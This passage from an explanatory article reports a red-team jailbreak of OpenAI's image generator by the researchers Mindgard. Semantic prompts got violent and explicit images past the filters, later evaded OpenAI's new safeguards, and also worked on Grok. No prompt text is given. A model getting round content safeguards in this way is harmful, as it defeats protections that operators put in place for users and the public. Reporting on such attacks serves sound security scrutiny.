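A good enough prompt filter could in principle uncover the hidden meaning of a semantic attack. But if Mindgard's prompt contained no harmful request, the prompt filter had nothing to uncover, and the failure lay with the generator and the check of the finished image. Malwarebytes notes that none of the safeguards described in OpenAI's documentation stopped the prompt. The case doesn't show how often such prompts work, because a demonstration needs only a few successes.

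OpenAI replied, "After investigating this trend, we've introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt." It also said it has several layers of protection, which TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* describes as a combination of automated filters and human oversight.

InternetUA reports that the researchers then found other ways around these new safeguards. According to another account of the BBC's report, they got around an earlier attempt to block the prompt, before OpenAI's statement. At least one fix therefore seems to have failed against a variant, but it is less certain that the later safeguards did. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, quoted by TechCentral.ie, calls the situation a "cat-and-mouse game".

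According to InternetUA, OpenAI's guidelines prohibit erotic content and extreme violence except in certain educational, historical, artistic or news contexts. Such rules are hard to enforce because a filter has to account for the context as well as the image, and the person writing the prompt supplies much of that context. This may be one reason RISE succeeded about six times as often with graphic violence as with nudity on GPT-Image-2.

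Blocking a prompt on one service also does not protect the others. *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (Axios, July 2026) reported that Mindgard's jailbreak also worked on SpaceXAI's chatbot, Grok. With little or no further instruction, the researchers obtained images of nude women and bloody body parts.
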